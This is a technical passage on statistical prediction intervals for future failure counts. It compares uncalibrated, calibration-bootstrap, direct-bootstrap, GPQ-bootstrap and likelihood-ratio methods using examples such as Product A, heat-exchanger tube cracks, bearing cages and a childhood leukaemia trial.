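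The ratio is almost 1 for a count of 32, because the curve that fits the past failures already predicts that number. The ratio is much smaller for a count of 60, because no single curve fits both the past failures and that future count well. The 95% interval contains every y for which −2 log Λ(y) is at most 3.84, the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The statistic follows that distribution in large samples because the free model has one more parameter.

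For the constant-rate example with a past count of x and equal windows, the statistic has a simple formula:

−2 log Λ(y) = 2[x log x + y log y − (x + y) log((x + y)/2)].

With x = 80, the likelihood ratio statistic is 3.65 for y = 106 and 3.91 for y = 107. The 95% cutoff is 3.84, so the upper limit is 106. The lower limit, found the same way, is 58. The table compares the four intervals for this example.

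| Method | 95% interval after 80 past events |
|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 63 to 98 |
| Direct bootstrap | 56 to 106 |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 57 to 107 |
| Likelihood ratio | 58 to 106 |

The last three are about 40% longer than the first, as the variance formula requires when the windows are equal.

Tian and colleagues tested the likelihood-ratio method on Weibull lifetimes, with 5 to 45 expected failures and 5,000 simulated data sets per condition. Its coverage was similar to that of the direct bootstrap and the GPQ-bootstrap, which each needed 5,000 refits per data set. The likelihood-ratio method needs only one pair of fits for each candidate count. It is less reliable for simple Poisson and binomial counts when the expected number of events is very small, but replacing a count of zero with 0.5 largely fixes this.

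### Two meanings of calibration

Any method that gives an upper bound at every level also defines a predictive distribution, whose quantile at each level is the bound at that level. In *Frequentist prediction intervals and predictive distributions*, Lawless and Fredette (2005) treated a predictive distribution as a confidence distribution, one whose quantiles are limits with a stated coverage, and gave ways to compute it from a pivotal or approximately pivotal quantity. Under certain conditions, their distributions are closer on average to the true distribution of the future quantity than the uncalibrated ones.

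For the calibration-bootstrap, the predictive distribution is

F(y) = H[G(y)],

where G(y) is the fitted binomial probability of at most y failures and H(u) is the simulated coverage of an uncalibrated upper bound at level u. For Product A, the large-sample formula for H turns the fitted probabilities of 98.8% at 45 failures and 99.2% at 46 into about 94.7% and 95.7%, so 46 is the first count to reach 95%. A forecaster can therefore describe the same bound as the 99% point of the fitted distribution or the 95% point of a wider one.

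This is why writers disagree about which intervals are calibrated. Cox and Beran use "calibration" for a procedure that adjusts the level of an uncalibrated bound. Tian and colleagues reserve the word for that procedure in their 2020 paper and classify the direct bootstrap and the GPQ-bootstrap as predictive-distribution methods. *Calibrating generalized predictive distributions* (2021) instead defines calibration as a property of a predictive distribution, which is calibrated if the sets to which it gives 95% probability have at least 95% coverage. By that definition, a direct-bootstrap or Bayesian interval is calibrated whenever its coverage is high enough, even if its level was never adjusted.

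### Four upper bounds for Product A

Tian and colleagues applied three of the corrected methods to Product A, each with 10,000 simulated data sets.

| Method | 95% upper bound | Units at risk in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 42 | 9,920 |
| Calibration-bootstrap | 46 | Varies between simulated data sets |
| Direct bootstrap | 47 | 9,920 |
| GPQ-bootstrap | 47 | 9,920 |

The three corrected methods give the same 95% lower bound, 20, and the same 90% bounds, 23 and 43. The direct bootstrap's 95% interval for the cumulative count at month 60 is 100 to 127, and the calibration-bootstrap's is 100 to 126.

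Tian and colleagues attribute the calibration-bootstrap's less accurate coverage to the difference shown in the last column of the table. The two averaging methods use the known 9,920 survivors in every binomial distribution, while the calibration-bootstrap computes its adjusted level from simulated groups whose numbers of survivors vary.

In Product A, the simulated number of survivors varies by only about nine units, which changes the expected number of failures by 0.03, too little to explain much of the gap between 46 and 47. In small groups the number at risk varies more, and the effect is larger. But in the simulations by Tian and colleagues, the calibration-bootstrap was least accurate when only a small share of units had failed by the forecast date, which is when the number of survivors varies least. The explanation is therefore probably incomplete.

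Another likely cause is that the calibration-bootstrap applies one adjusted level to the original binomial, while the other two methods build a new distribution. The results can differ slightly when the refitted chances of failure are skewed. Because a bound must be a whole number, a small difference can put the bounds one failure apart. For Product A, that extra failure adds only about one percentage point to the probability that the bound holds.

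## How the number of observed events affects accuracy

The corrected methods give nearly the same bounds for Product A because its data contain 80 failures. When only a few events have been observed, the methods' upper bounds can differ by thousands of events.

Nuclear power plants provide an extreme case of prediction from very few observed events. Their heat exchangers typically have 10,000 to 20,000 stainless steel tubes each, according to Nechval's *Predictive Inferences for a Future Number of Failures*. Stress corrosion slowly cracks some of the tubes, and engineers look for the cracks at periodic inspections. The 2020 paper by Tian and colleagues includes a fleet of steam generators with 20,000 tubes in all. Inspectors found one cracked tube after the first year, another after the second and six more after the third. The goal is to predict how many more tubes will crack by the end of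 the tenth year.

### Why 20,000 tubes hold so little information

A Weibull curve has a height and a shape, and the data have to determine both. When few units have failed, the survivors affect only the height, because the fitted share of failures at the end of observation has to match the observed share. The shape depends on how the failures are spread over time. If r units fail at ages t₁ to t_r and observation stops at age t_c, the maximum likelihood estimate of the shape is very nearly

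β̂ = r / Σ log(t_c/t_i).

This formula does not include the number of units. Failures that bunch near the end of observation produce small logarithms and a steep curve, while evenly spread failures give a shape near 1.

The formula also shows how precise the estimate is. Each term log(t_c/t_i), multiplied by the true shape β, behaves like an exponential variable with mean 1. The ratio β̂/β therefore equals r/G, where G is the sum of r such variables. The table gives the range that contains this ratio in 90% of data sets.

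| Observed failures | Estimated shape divided by true shape |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 to 2.54 |
| 8 | 0.61 to 2.01 |
| 20 | 0.72 to 1.51 |
| 45 | 0.80 to 1.30 |
| 80 | 0.84 to 1.21 |

With eight failures, an estimate can easily be twice the true shape, whether the eight came from 2,000 units or 2 million.

The tube data are slightly less informative than the table implies, because an inspection shows only the year in which a tube cracked. A crack in the third year contributes F(3) − F(2) to the likelihood, the chance of cracking at some time in that year. The full likelihood is

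F(1) × [F(2) − F(1)] × [F(3) − F(2)]⁶ × [1 − F(3)]¹⁹⁹⁹².

Its maximum is at a shape of 2.531 and a scale of 66 years. The shape's standard error is about 1.0, compared with 0.17 for Product A.

Under the fitted curve, a surviving tube has a 0.00797 chance of cracking by the end of year ten, so the forecast is about 159 further cracks. If the same eight cracks had occurred among 200,000 tubes, each tube's chance would be a tenth as large and the forecast would still be about 160.

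### The simulation of 120 conditions

In their simulation, Tian and colleagues varied the expected number of failures by the forecast date (5 to 45) independently of the share of the group those failures represented (5%, 10% or 20%). Another 10% or 20% of the original group was expected to fail in the forecast window. The groups therefore had 25 to 900 units, and the expected future count ranged from 2.5 to 180.

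The fourth factor, the Weibull shape, took the values 0.5, 0.8, 2 and 4, but it does not affect coverage in this design. Raising every lifetime to the same power changes the shape but not the order of the failures, the share that fail by each date or the fitted chance of failure in the window. The 120 combinations are therefore 30 different conditions, each run four times with fresh random numbers. This helps explain why Tian and colleagues could describe the results as generally consistent and print only a few of the plots.

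The study dropped data sets with fewer than two failures, at most 3.7% of them, and applied the same rule to the 5,000 simulated copies of each remaining data set. The rule can discard a much larger share of the copies. If a forecaster has seen two failures in a large group, about 40% of the copies will have none or one, compared with about 2% if the forecaster has seen six. The remaining copies have too many failures on average, so the refits for very small data sets don't fairly represent the estimation error.

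### The uncalibrated bounds

The coverage of the uncalibrated bounds did not approach the nominal level as the expected number of events rose from 5 to 45, as the large-sample theorem predicts. The theorem's formula gives the limiting coverage levels, which depend on v₁, the ratio of estimation variance to chance variance. The two shares in the design determine v₁.

| Failed by the forecast date | Fail in the window | Future events per past event | v₁ | Limiting coverage of an uncalibrated 95% bound |
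|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 86% |
| 20% | 20% | 1 | 3.2 | 79% |
| 10% | 10% | 1 | 3.0 | 79% |
| 10% | 20% | 2 | 8.0 | 71% |
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 7.7 | 71% |
| 5% | 20% | 4 | 21.5 | 64% |

In the last row, the nominal 95% lower and upper bounds together form a nominal 90% interval, which contains the count about 27% of the time.

In the table, coverage depends almost entirely on the number of future events per past event. Conditions with the same ratio have nearly the same coverage, although the share of failed units differs by a factor of two. Tian and colleagues observed that coverage got worse as the share of failed units fell, and attributed this to less information or fewer events before the forecast date. But the simulation held the expected number of those events fixed while it lowered the share, so the group had to be larger. Getting 45 failures from 5% of the units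 instead of 20% takes 900 units instead of 225, and a window in which 20% of them fail then produces 180 future events instead of 45.

Very small counts do not change the coverage of the uncalibrated upper bound much. In the constant-rate model with five events expected in each of two equal windows, an exact sum over all possible past counts gives the 95% upper bound a coverage of 88.3%, compared with a limit of 87.8% for an infinitely large group. The uncalibrated lower bound has a higher coverage of 92.8% because counts are whole numbers, which makes it more conservative. In the same setting, the corrected Bayesian upper bound with the Jeffreys prior has a coverage of 96.3%.

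### The corrected bounds

The direct bootstrap and the GPQ-bootstrap both average the distribution of the count over plausible parameter values. They had similar coverage except when only five events were expected. Their upper bounds held slightly more often than the nominal level. Their lower bounds were more accurate than those of the calibration-bootstrap in every respect that Tian and colleagues compared. The coverage of both methods hardly changed with the share of failed units.

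The calibration-bootstrap, which adjusts the level of the uncalibrated bound, was sensitive to the share of units that had failed. When that share was 5%, coverage was above the nominal level for its lower bounds and below it for its upper bounds. It did better than the averaging methods for only a few of the upper bounds. Tian and colleagues concluded that under heavy censoring the method needs extremely large samples for its coverage to come close to the nominal level.

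### Why calibrated bounds come out too low

The calibration-bootstrap's lower bound holds too often and its upper bound fails too often, so both bounds are too low. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the simulated number of survivors, but that can only be part of the reason. A larger part is probably that, when events are few, estimation error tends to multiply a forecast by some factor, while calibration moves the two bounds by a number of standard deviations.

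Suppose a fitted model predicts 100 future events. Suppose also that such estimates are at most half the true value in 5% of data sets and at least double it in another 5%. Chance variation in the future count has a standard deviation of only 10, so it can be ignored here. A correct 95% upper bound is then about 200, and a correct 95% lower bound is about 50.

The calibration-bootstrap proceeds as follows:

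1. It simulates from the fitted model, so the simulated future counts are close to 100. In 5% of the simulated data sets, the refitted model predicts 50 or fewer.
2. Under a refitted prediction of 50, a count of 100 is (100 − 50)/√50, or 7.1 standard deviations too high.
3. The upper bound therefore goes 7.1 standard deviations above the fitted prediction. The standard deviation there is √100, so the bound is 171.
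4. At the other end, 5% of the refitted models predict 200 or more. A count of 100 is then (200 − 100)/√200, again 7.1 standard deviations, too low. The lower bound is 29.

Both bounds are too low. If the estimates' multiplicative error is lognormal, the upper bound of 171 has about 90% coverage and the lower bound of 29 has 99.8%. The direct bootstrap takes its bounds from the refitted predictions, which range from 50 to 200, so they are close to the correct ones.

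The problem shrinks as events accumulate. If estimates were off by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the calibrated upper bound would be 109.5 and the correct one 110. At a constant event rate, reaching that precision takes about 300 past events, and a model with an unknown shape needs more.

### The tube forecast

For the heat-exchanger tubes, Tian and colleagues obtained these bounds on the number of further cracks in the next seven years.

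| Bound | Uncalibrated | Direct bootstrap | GPQ-bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% lower | 138 | 28 | 23 |
| 90% lower | 142 | 43 | 34 |
| 90% upper | 176 | 1,627 | 888 |
| 95% upper | 180 | 4,343 | 1,890 |

The uncalibrated interval from 138 to 180 is narrow because it reflects only the spread of the fitted binomial, which has a mean of 159 and a standard deviation of 12.6. It leaves out the uncertainty in the Weibull shape β, which was estimated from eight cracks. The Weibull curve multiplies the cumulative number of cracks by about (10/3)^β between year three and year ten, so a small change in β changes the prediction a lot. If the true shape is 1.5, one standard error below the estimate, about 41 more tubes will crack. A shape of 3.5 gives about 525, and a shape of 4.5 about 1,700.

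The interval from 138 to 180 is therefore right only if the true shape is between roughly 2.4 and 2.6, even when the height of the curve at year three is correct. The large-sample formula, which is crude with eight events, gives a v₁ of about 270 and coverage of about 8%, compared with the nominal 90%.

Tian and colleagues could not compute any calibrated bounds for these data. The method needs the quantiles of the simulated levels u*, and the 5% and 10% quantiles were almost 0 while the 90% and 95% quantiles were almost 1. Each bound would be the quantile of the fitted binomial at one of these extreme levels, but that distribution has practically no probability where the bound should be. It gives a count of 4,343 or more a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰⁰⁰. Standard computer arithmetic rounds a level to 100% if it is within about 10⁻¹⁶ of 100%, and the 100% quantile is all 19,992 surviving tubes.

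The averaging methods don't need such a level, so their bounds can be computed, but they cannot make up for the missing information. Tian and colleagues say the upper bounds may have no practical meaning except as a warning of how uncertain the ten-year forecast is. A plant operator learns from them that the data are compatible with a few dozen cracks or with a few thousand, and that another year or two of inspections would help more than a better formula.

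### Direct bootstrap or GPQ-bootstrap

The two averaging methods give upper limits for the tube forecast that differ by a factor of more than two. To find out which method to trust, Tian and colleagues ran a second simulation that resembled the tube data, with five expected failures among 5,000 units and a Weibull shape parameter of 2. They varied the share of units that failed in the forecast window.

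The GPQ-bootstrap had better coverage overall. The direct bootstrap's lower and upper bounds were both larger, so its upper bounds held too often and its lower bounds not often enough. In a typical simulated data set, the direct bootstrap's refitted chances of failure were larger and more spread out than the GPQ-bootstrap's.

The formula for the estimated shape explains the difference. Because β̂/β equals r/G, the true shape equals β̂ × G/r. The GPQ-bootstrap inverts the simulated errors, so it correctly multiplies the estimate by G/r, while the direct bootstrap multiplies it by r/G. These two factors have different tails when r is small.

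| Observed failures | 95% point of G/r (GPQ-bootstrap) | 95% point of r/G (direct bootstrap) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.64 | 2.01 |
| 80 | 1.19 | 1.21 |

For the tubes, the factors 1.64 and 2.01 give shapes of about 4.2 and 5.1. If the height at year three is held at its fitted value, these shapes correspond to about 1,150 and 3,300 further cracks. The actual bounds of 1,890 and 4,343 are higher because the height is also uncertain and the inspections don't show exactly when the tubes cracked. Product A had 80 failures, so the factors are almost equal, and the two methods gave the same bounds.

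Tian and colleagues recommend the direct bootstrap for general use, partly because it works for any lifetime distribution. But in their second simulation, the GPQ-bootstrap did better when the data contained fewer than about ten events, all the units were the same age, and very few had failed.

### Six bearing-cage failures

The bearing-cage data have even fewer events than the tube data, but the forecast is far more useful. Six cages had failed and 1,697 were still in service, at many different ages. These are the bounds for the number of failures over the next 300 hours of flying per aircraft.

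| Method | 95% lower | 90% lower | 90% upper | 95% upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 2 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Calibration-bootstrap | 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| Direct bootstrap | 1 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| GPQ-bootstrap | 1 | 2 | 13 | 20 |

The uncalibrated bounds are those of a Poisson distribution with a mean of about 5. The predicted number of failures is therefore slightly smaller than the number already in the data, while the tube forecast is for about 20 times as many, so estimation error has much less effect here. The engines' different ages also help, because the older engines already provide data on cages at ages that the younger engines will reach during the year.

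The calibration-bootstrap is computable here and agrees with the direct bootstrap. The GPQ-bootstrap gives a 95% upper bound of 20, the largest of the four, whereas for the tubes its bound was less than half the direct bootstrap's. A manager ordering spare cages would buy eight more using the GPQ bound than using the direct one. The published evidence does not show which bound's coverage is closer to 95%, and the second simulation does not cover this case because all its units started together.

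Correction matters in either case. If the manager stocked nine cages based on the uncalibrated bound, the chance of running out would be well above the nominal 5%.

### When the shape is known

Much of the uncertainty in the tube forecast comes from not knowing the shape of the curve. An engineer who knows the shape from earlier exchangers of the same design needs the eight cracks only to estimate the curve's height. Meeker studied this situation, also with heat-exchanger data. In that study, the forecaster has only the number of failures found at a first inspection and uses a Weibull model with a given shape to predict how many a later inspection will find.

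The past data then consist of a single count, so exact coverage can be calculated by summing over every count the first inspection could have produced, as in the constant-rate example. Likelihood-based intervals performed better than the alternatives, consistent with the later results of Tian and colleagues for the likelihood-ratio interval when the shape is unknown.

With a known shape and rare failures, the problem becomes the constant-rate one on a different clock. If age is replaced by age raised to the power β, failures arrive at a steady rate, and the ratio of window to history becomes

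(t_w/t_c)^β − 1,

where t_c is the age at the first inspection and t_w the age at the later one. For Product A, with ages of 48 and 60 months, the ratio is 0.40. For the tubes it is about 20.

If the tube shape were known to be 2.531, a 90% interval for the number of further cracks would run from roughly 85 to 275, instead of from 23 to 1,890. The uncalibrated interval from 138 to 180 would still have a coverage of only about 28%, because eight events are too few to estimate even the rate alone precisely enough to predict 159 further cracks. The interval from 85 to 275 also depends on the assumed shape being right. If the true shape were 1.5, the count would probably be near 41, far below the lower limit.

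### Where calibration does not help

Meng simulated uncalibrated and calibrated intervals for future failures over a range of conditions common in practice. In some conditions, the uncalibrated procedure performed poorly and a properly calibrated one did well. In exceptional cases, even the calibrated procedure performed poorly because the number of failures is a whole number.

When the expected count is very small, calibration may be unable to bring coverage to the requested level. Suppose that the true expected future count is 0.5. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of at most one event is 91.0%, of at most two 98.6% and of at most three 99.8%. The upper bound is therefore 2 for any requested level between 91.0% and 98.6%. If calibration raises the level from 95% to 98%, the bound stays at 2. Raising the level to 99% moves the bound to 3 and increases coverage from 98.6% to 99.8%,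 and no adjustment of the level can bring coverage to 95%.

Lower bounds have the same difficulty over a wider range. When the expected count is below about 3, the chance of no events is more than 5%, so a 95% lower bound has to be 0 and therefore always holds.

These cases concern the number of future events, not the number already observed. They can arise even for a manufacturer with 500 past failures who forecasts the next week in a small region. Estimation error matters little there, and the uncalibrated bound is already as accurate as a whole-number bound can be. Calibration helps most when the expected future count is large compared with the past count.

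### Units, past events and future events

People use "sample size" for the number of units, the number of events already observed and sometimes the number of events expected in the forecast. The three have different effects on an interval. For a constant event rate with r past events and m expected future ones, the coverage of an uncalibrated interval depends on the ratio m/r. A corrected 95% interval extends on either side of the forecast by a proportion of about

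1.96 × √(1/r + 1/m).

The number of units appears in neither expression, provided that only a small share of them have events.

| Units | Past events | Expected future events | Coverage of uncalibrated 95% interval | Uncalibrated width, either side | Corrected width, either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80 | 80 | 83% | 22% | 31% |
| 1,000,000 | 80 | 80 | 83% | 22% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 320 | 80 | 92% | 22% | 25% |
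| 10,000 | 80 | 320 | 62% | 11% | 25% |
| 40,000 | 320 | 320 | 83% | 11% | 15% |

The first two rows are identical although one group has a hundred times as many units as the other. The number of units matters more in small groups with many failures, partly because the future count cannot exceed the number of survivors. That limit is about 20 in the smallest groups that Tian and colleagues simulated, which had 25 units and five expected failures.

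More past events improve both coverage and width (third row), but the uncalibrated interval stays the same width, 22% either side, with 80 past events or 320. A reader therefore cannot tell from an uncalibrated interval whether it was based on many past events or few.

**Expected future events.** As the expected count grows, chance variation shrinks relative to the forecast, and so do both intervals. The uncalibrated interval narrows too much. From the first row to the fourth, its width halves and its coverage drops from 83% to 62%. The corrected interval narrows only from 31% to 25%. With 80 past events, it cannot get narrower than about 22%, however many future events the forecast covers.

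When the forecaster must also estimate a Weibull shape, the term 1/r grows by a factor that depends on how far ahead the forecast extends. The factor is about 2.4 for Product A, so its 80 failures predict the next year about as well as 33 failures would if the shape were known and the rate constant. The factor is about 13.5 for the tubes, so their eight cracks are equivalent to less than one crack under the same conditions.

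## When the model is wrong or the forecast reaches far ahead

The widest bounds in the heat-exchanger forecast account for uncertainty about the shape and scale of a Weibull curve, but not for the possibility that the tubes don't follow a Weibull curve. Simulating more data from the fitted curve would not account for that possibility either.

### Why simulation does not reveal a wrong model

Suppose that lifetimes follow a Weibull distribution but the forecaster fits a lognormal, under which the logarithm of the lifetime is normal. The calibration-bootstrap and averaging methods then simulate lognormal lifetimes and fit a lognormal curve to each simulated data set, so the fitted family is always correct within the simulation. The intervals widen to allow for the scatter of the refitted curves, but not for the distance between the fitted curve and the true one.

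The error is often undetectable in the real data too. If we treat the fitted Weibull curve for Product A as the truth, we can choose a lognormal curve and a Fréchet curve (the distribution of the reciprocal of a Weibull variable) that agree with it at months 24 and 48. Over the first 48 months, the three curves never differ by more than about two failures among 10,000 units, but after that they separate.

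| Forecast up to month | Weibull | Lognormal | Fréchet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 32 | 29 | 28 |
| 120 | 238 | 187 | 162 |
| 240 | 803 | 502 | 390 |

The table gives the expected number of failures after month 48. The choice of family changes the forecast by 3 or 4 failures one year ahead and by a factor of two sixteen years ahead.

Tian and colleagues drew the same comparison for Weibull shapes of 1, 2 and 4, using curves that agree at two points inside the observed range. Beyond that range, the Weibull curve always gave the most failures and the Fréchet the fewest. So if the true distribution is Weibull and the forecaster fits a lognormal, every interval method predicts too few events.

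The damage to coverage depends on the shortfall b in the expected count and the standard deviation s of the forecast error. A calibrated 95% upper bound holds with a probability of about

Φ(1.645 − b/s).

For the lognormal forecast of Product A's next 12 months, b is about 2.7 failures and s is about 8, so the bound holds about 90% of the time. With 100,000 units, b is ten times as large but s is only about three times as large, so coverage drops to about 70%. With a million units, it is below 5%. As the group grows, estimation error leaves the coverage of an uncalibrated bound at a fixed wrong value, whereas a wrong model drives the coverage of even a calibrated bound towards zero.

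A very large group at least gives the forecaster a chance to notice that the model is wrong. Among a million units, the Weibull curve predicts about 980 failures in the first 12 months and the lognormal about 870, a gap of more than three standard deviations. Among 10,000 units, the predictions are about 10 and 9, and no test could distinguish them.

### Event probabilities for individual patients

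Clinical trials test these ideas on human data, where nobody knows the true curve. The forecast matters because an interim analysis held after too few or too many events can distort the false positive rate. According to Ratti and colleagues, the earlier interval methods for this problem were uncalibrated.

Their own method starts with each patient who is still under observation. For a patient followed for a time τ so far, the chance of an observed event in the next Δ years is

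p = [∫ f(u) G(u) du] / [S(τ) G(τ)],

where the integral runs from τ to τ + Δ. Here f is the density of the event time, S is the chance of having had no event, and G is the chance of not having dropped out. The density and S can depend on the treatment and other characteristics. If events and dropouts occur at constant rates of 10% and 5% a year, a patient has a 30% chance of an observed event in four years. Without dropouts, the chance would be 33%.

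The method then simulates new data in three steps.

1. For each patient who has had an event, draw a new event time from the fitted curve, restricted to the period for which that patient was followed. Do the same with the dropout times of patients who have dropped out. Leave all the others as they are.
2. Refit the models and recompute every remaining patient's chance p.
3. Repeat many times and average the resulting Poisson-binomial distributions, as in the direct bootstrap. The quantiles of the average are the limits.

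Keeping each patient's status fixed also removes the uncertainty about the number of past events. In the Product A example, the curve's shape still varies, but its height at the forecast date hardly changes. Product A's v₁, the ratio of estimation variance to chance variance, is 0.96, and the shape accounts for 0.56 of that. A nominal 95% interval that allows for estimation uncertainty only in the shape would cover about 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the uncalibrated interval.

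Ratti and colleagues extend the theorem for the direct bootstrap to argue that coverage approaches the nominal level as trials get larger. That theorem requires the refitted parameters to vary as much as the original estimates do. The requirement fails in the simplest model, which has a constant event rate, because the refitted parameters vary much less when patient statuses are fixed.

### Two simulations of trials

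In their first simulation, Ratti and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the uncalibrated interval in 72 conditions. Each condition had 1,000 data sets of 1,000 patients, who entered over three years. Event times followed a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.6, so the event rate fell with time. The treatment cut the event rate by 20% or 80%. One, two or four years after enrolment closed, they forecast the number of events over the next one or four years. At the forecast date, half of the patients were still under observation without an event.

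Coverage of the bootstrap interval was close to 95% overall. It was lower for the four-year forecasts and slightly higher when follow-up was more mature. Dropouts lowered it a little, mainly in the long forecasts. The intervals were wider for long forecasts and early ones, but the extra width did not always improve coverage. Coverage fell mostly when both limits shifted upwards, so that the interval overestimated the number of events.

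Any method should do fairly well under these conditions, because the expected number of future events is never much more than half the number already seen. By the constant-rate formula, which ignores uncertainty about the shape, even the uncalibrated interval should cover roughly 89% to 94% of the time. Calibration could therefore improve coverage by only a few percentage points in this simulation, and the results are no guide to trials with few events. The bootstrap also used only 100 simulated data sets for each interval, to save computing time.

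The second simulation had 24 conditions and no dropouts. Ratti and colleagues again generated Weibull event times, then fitted a Weibull model, a generalized gamma model and three spline models to them. The generalized gamma has an extra parameter and includes the Weibull and lognormal as special cases. Royston and Parmar's spline models let the curve bend at one, two or three points called knots.

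With the correct Weibull model, coverage stayed close to 95% in almost every condition. The largest loss was about five percentage points, in four-year forecasts made soon after enrolment closed, with a weak treatment effect. The more flexible models usually had similar coverage but wider intervals. Their lower limits tended to be too low, especially when most patients had not yet had an event. Adding knots brought no systematic improvement.

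Flexible models did worst in early, long forecasts when only 20% of the patients were still at risk. With a weak treatment effect, the 95% range computed from the true parameters there is about 136 to 160 further events among some 200 patients. The range is narrow because most of the remaining patients will have an event. Both limits of the flexible models were too low, and a small shift is enough to make such a narrow interval miss the likely counts.

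All five models can in principle reproduce a Weibull curve, so the simulation measures how much unneeded flexibility worsens the forecasts. It cannot measure the effect of using a model that is too simple.

### The leukaemia trial

The childhood leukaemia trial is an example of this. Ratti and colleagues computed 95% intervals with 5,000 simulated data sets for each of 13 models, using only the data from June 2017, when 164 of the 809 children had had an event. The table shows five of the models.

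| Date | Further events | Weibull | Log-logistic | Lognormal | Generalized gamma | Weibull spline, one knot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2017 | 17 | 8–24 | 8–23 | 8–23 | 6–20 | 6–20 |
| June 2018 | 29 | 19–41 | 18–40 | 17–39 | 13–33 | 13–33 |
| Dec 2018 | 43 | 29–56 | 28–55 | 27–52 | 20–44 | 19–44 |
| June 2019 | 50 | 39–71 | 38–68 | 35–65 | 26–53 | 25–53 |
| Dec 2019 | 53 | 49–84 | 47–81 | 44–76 | 31–62 | 30–62 |
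| June 2020 | 55 | 58–97 | 55–93 | 51–87 | 36–69 | 34–70 |
| Dec 2020 | 60 | 67–110 | 63–104 | 58–97 | 41–76 | 38–78 |
| June 2021 | 62 | 75–121 | 71–115 | 65–106 | 45–85 | 42–85 |

The intervals from the three simple models contained the outcome for the first two and a half years. The Weibull interval then missed at the last three dates, the log-logistic at the last two and the lognormal at the last one. All three models predicted too many events. For the final analysis, the Weibull interval corresponded to a cumulative count of 239 to 285, but the trial recorded 226.

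Widening the interval would not have been a sensible fix. The observed count lies about three standard deviations below the centre of the final Weibull interval, so the forecaster would have needed roughly a 99.8% interval to include it.

The prediction intervals from the generalized gamma and all nine spline models contained the final count. Only one of these models, a log-logistic spline with two knots, missed the count at any date. Its upper limit was 42 in December 2018, when the count was 43. The other flexible models nearly missed too, with upper limits between 43 and 45 at that date.

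The generalized gamma intervals succeeded at the end partly because the model's errors cancelled. Their centre was about 40 events for the first two years and 25 for the next two, while the children had 50 and then 12. The early shortfall offset the late excess, and the predicted total was nearly right. The Weibull model was close for the first two years, with a centre of 55, but its centre for the next two was 43.

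There was reason to suspect the simple models before 2021. Each implies that a suitable transformation of the survival curve is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of time, but Ratti and colleagues found in the 2017 data that none of the plots was straight. The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, which reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters, were less helpful. The Akaike criterion favoured the flexible models, but the Bayesian criterion, which penalises extra parameters more heavily, ranked the lognormal third best, and the lognormal interval missed the final count.

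This is one trial, and its eight dates share events, so it cannot establish a coverage rate for any model. It does show that a good short-term record can mislead. In December 2018, the Weibull interval comfortably contained the count, while the flexible models' intervals barely did. A monitor comparing the models then would probably have chosen the Weibull.

### Failures that nobody has reported yet

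A model can describe lifetimes correctly and still give too low a forecast because the manufacturer has not yet recorded some past failures. The effect grows with the number of events. Suppose failures occur at a constant rate, with 80 expected in each of two equal windows. If a tenth of the past failures are still unreported, a 95% upper bound that would be correct with full reporting holds only about 83% of the time. If three-tenths are unreported, it holds about 29% of the time. With 10 expected failures in each window, the bound holds about 91% and 78% of the time, because chance variation is larger relative to the shortfall.

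Kann studied two corrections. The simpler one moves the forecast date back. If every report took exactly three months, the data would be complete up to three months ago, so the forecaster could treat that date as the end of observation and lengthen the forecast window by three months. When delays vary, the forecaster can move the date back by the mean or median delay.

The alternative correction estimates how many failures are missing. If 60% of reports arrive within two months, each reported failure from two months ago counts as 1/0.6, or about 1.67, failures. The forecaster adds these weights over all reported failures to estimate the true total, then creates artificial failure times for the missing ones. Both corrections need a good estimate of the distribution of delays, which a manufacturer may have from earlier products.

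Kann tested the upper bounds in simulations with mean delays of 10%, 20% and 30% of the observation period. One set of conditions had 10 expected failures among 1,000 units, and the other had 20 among 67. With the shortest delays and few failures, coverage was only slightly lower than it would have been with complete data. The gap widened as delays grew and was larger in the group of 67, where a larger share of units failed.

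Moving the date back by the median delay barely helped when delays were lognormal. Moving it back by the mean gave a cautious bound when delays were short, but the bound lost coverage as they lengthened. Estimating the missing failures worked better when delays were long. None of these bounds accounted for estimation error, so coverage fell below the nominal level for long forecast windows even with complete data. A forecaster would need to both correct for delay and calibrate the bounds.

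### A group of unknown size

A manufacturer who discovers a production fault often does not know how many units have it, because a faulty unit looks like any other until it fails. Kann starts with an interval for the number of faulty units, computes a calibrated prediction interval for each end of that interval, and takes the lowest lower limit and the highest upper limit.

When failures are rare, the size of the group hardly affects the prediction interval. In Kann's version of Product A, the calibrated 90% interval was 20 to 45 failures whether the group had about 8,200 units or 12,000, and the uncalibrated interval didn't change either.

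The group's size matters when a large share of its units fail. In another of Kann's examples, 20 units have failed by month 36, the group could have from 47 to 180 units, and the forecast covers the next 36 months.

| Assumed size of the group | Units still working | Estimated chance of failure | Calibrated 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 27 | 84% | 16–27 |
| 100 | 80 | 48% | 22–53 |
| 180 | 160 | 28% | 25–64 |

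The combined interval runs from 16 to 64. Its upper limit is more than twice the number of units that would remain if the group had 47 members. Kann expects such an interval to be very conservative, because the group's true size will rarely lie at either end of its range.

Kann's remedy is to average the calibrated limits for the possible sizes, weighting each by how plausible that size is. In a similar example with 17 failures, this shortened the interval from 11–49 to 14–41. But averaging limits does not give the correct limit for a mixture of distributions, as the example of three binomials for Product A showed. The shorter interval may therefore have too little coverage, and Kann left its coverage for future work. Averaging the predictive distributions over the possible sizes would be a better-founded way to use the same information.

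### Events that cluster

The binomial model assumes that units fail independently once their chances of failure are known. Small departures from independence matter a great deal in large groups. If any two of m units have a correlation ρ between their failures, the variance of the count is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

times the binomial variance. For Product A's 9,920 survivors, a correlation of only 0.0001 doubles the variance. A correlation of that size would arise if the failure rate of the whole fleet varied by about 18% from one year to the next, for example with the weather. The calibrated 90% interval for Product A would then have a coverage of about 82%.

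Statisticians call such extra variation overdispersion. A forecaster can learn little about it from the failure times of one group over one period, because every unit shared the same conditions. The forecaster needs counts from several groups or periods to estimate it.

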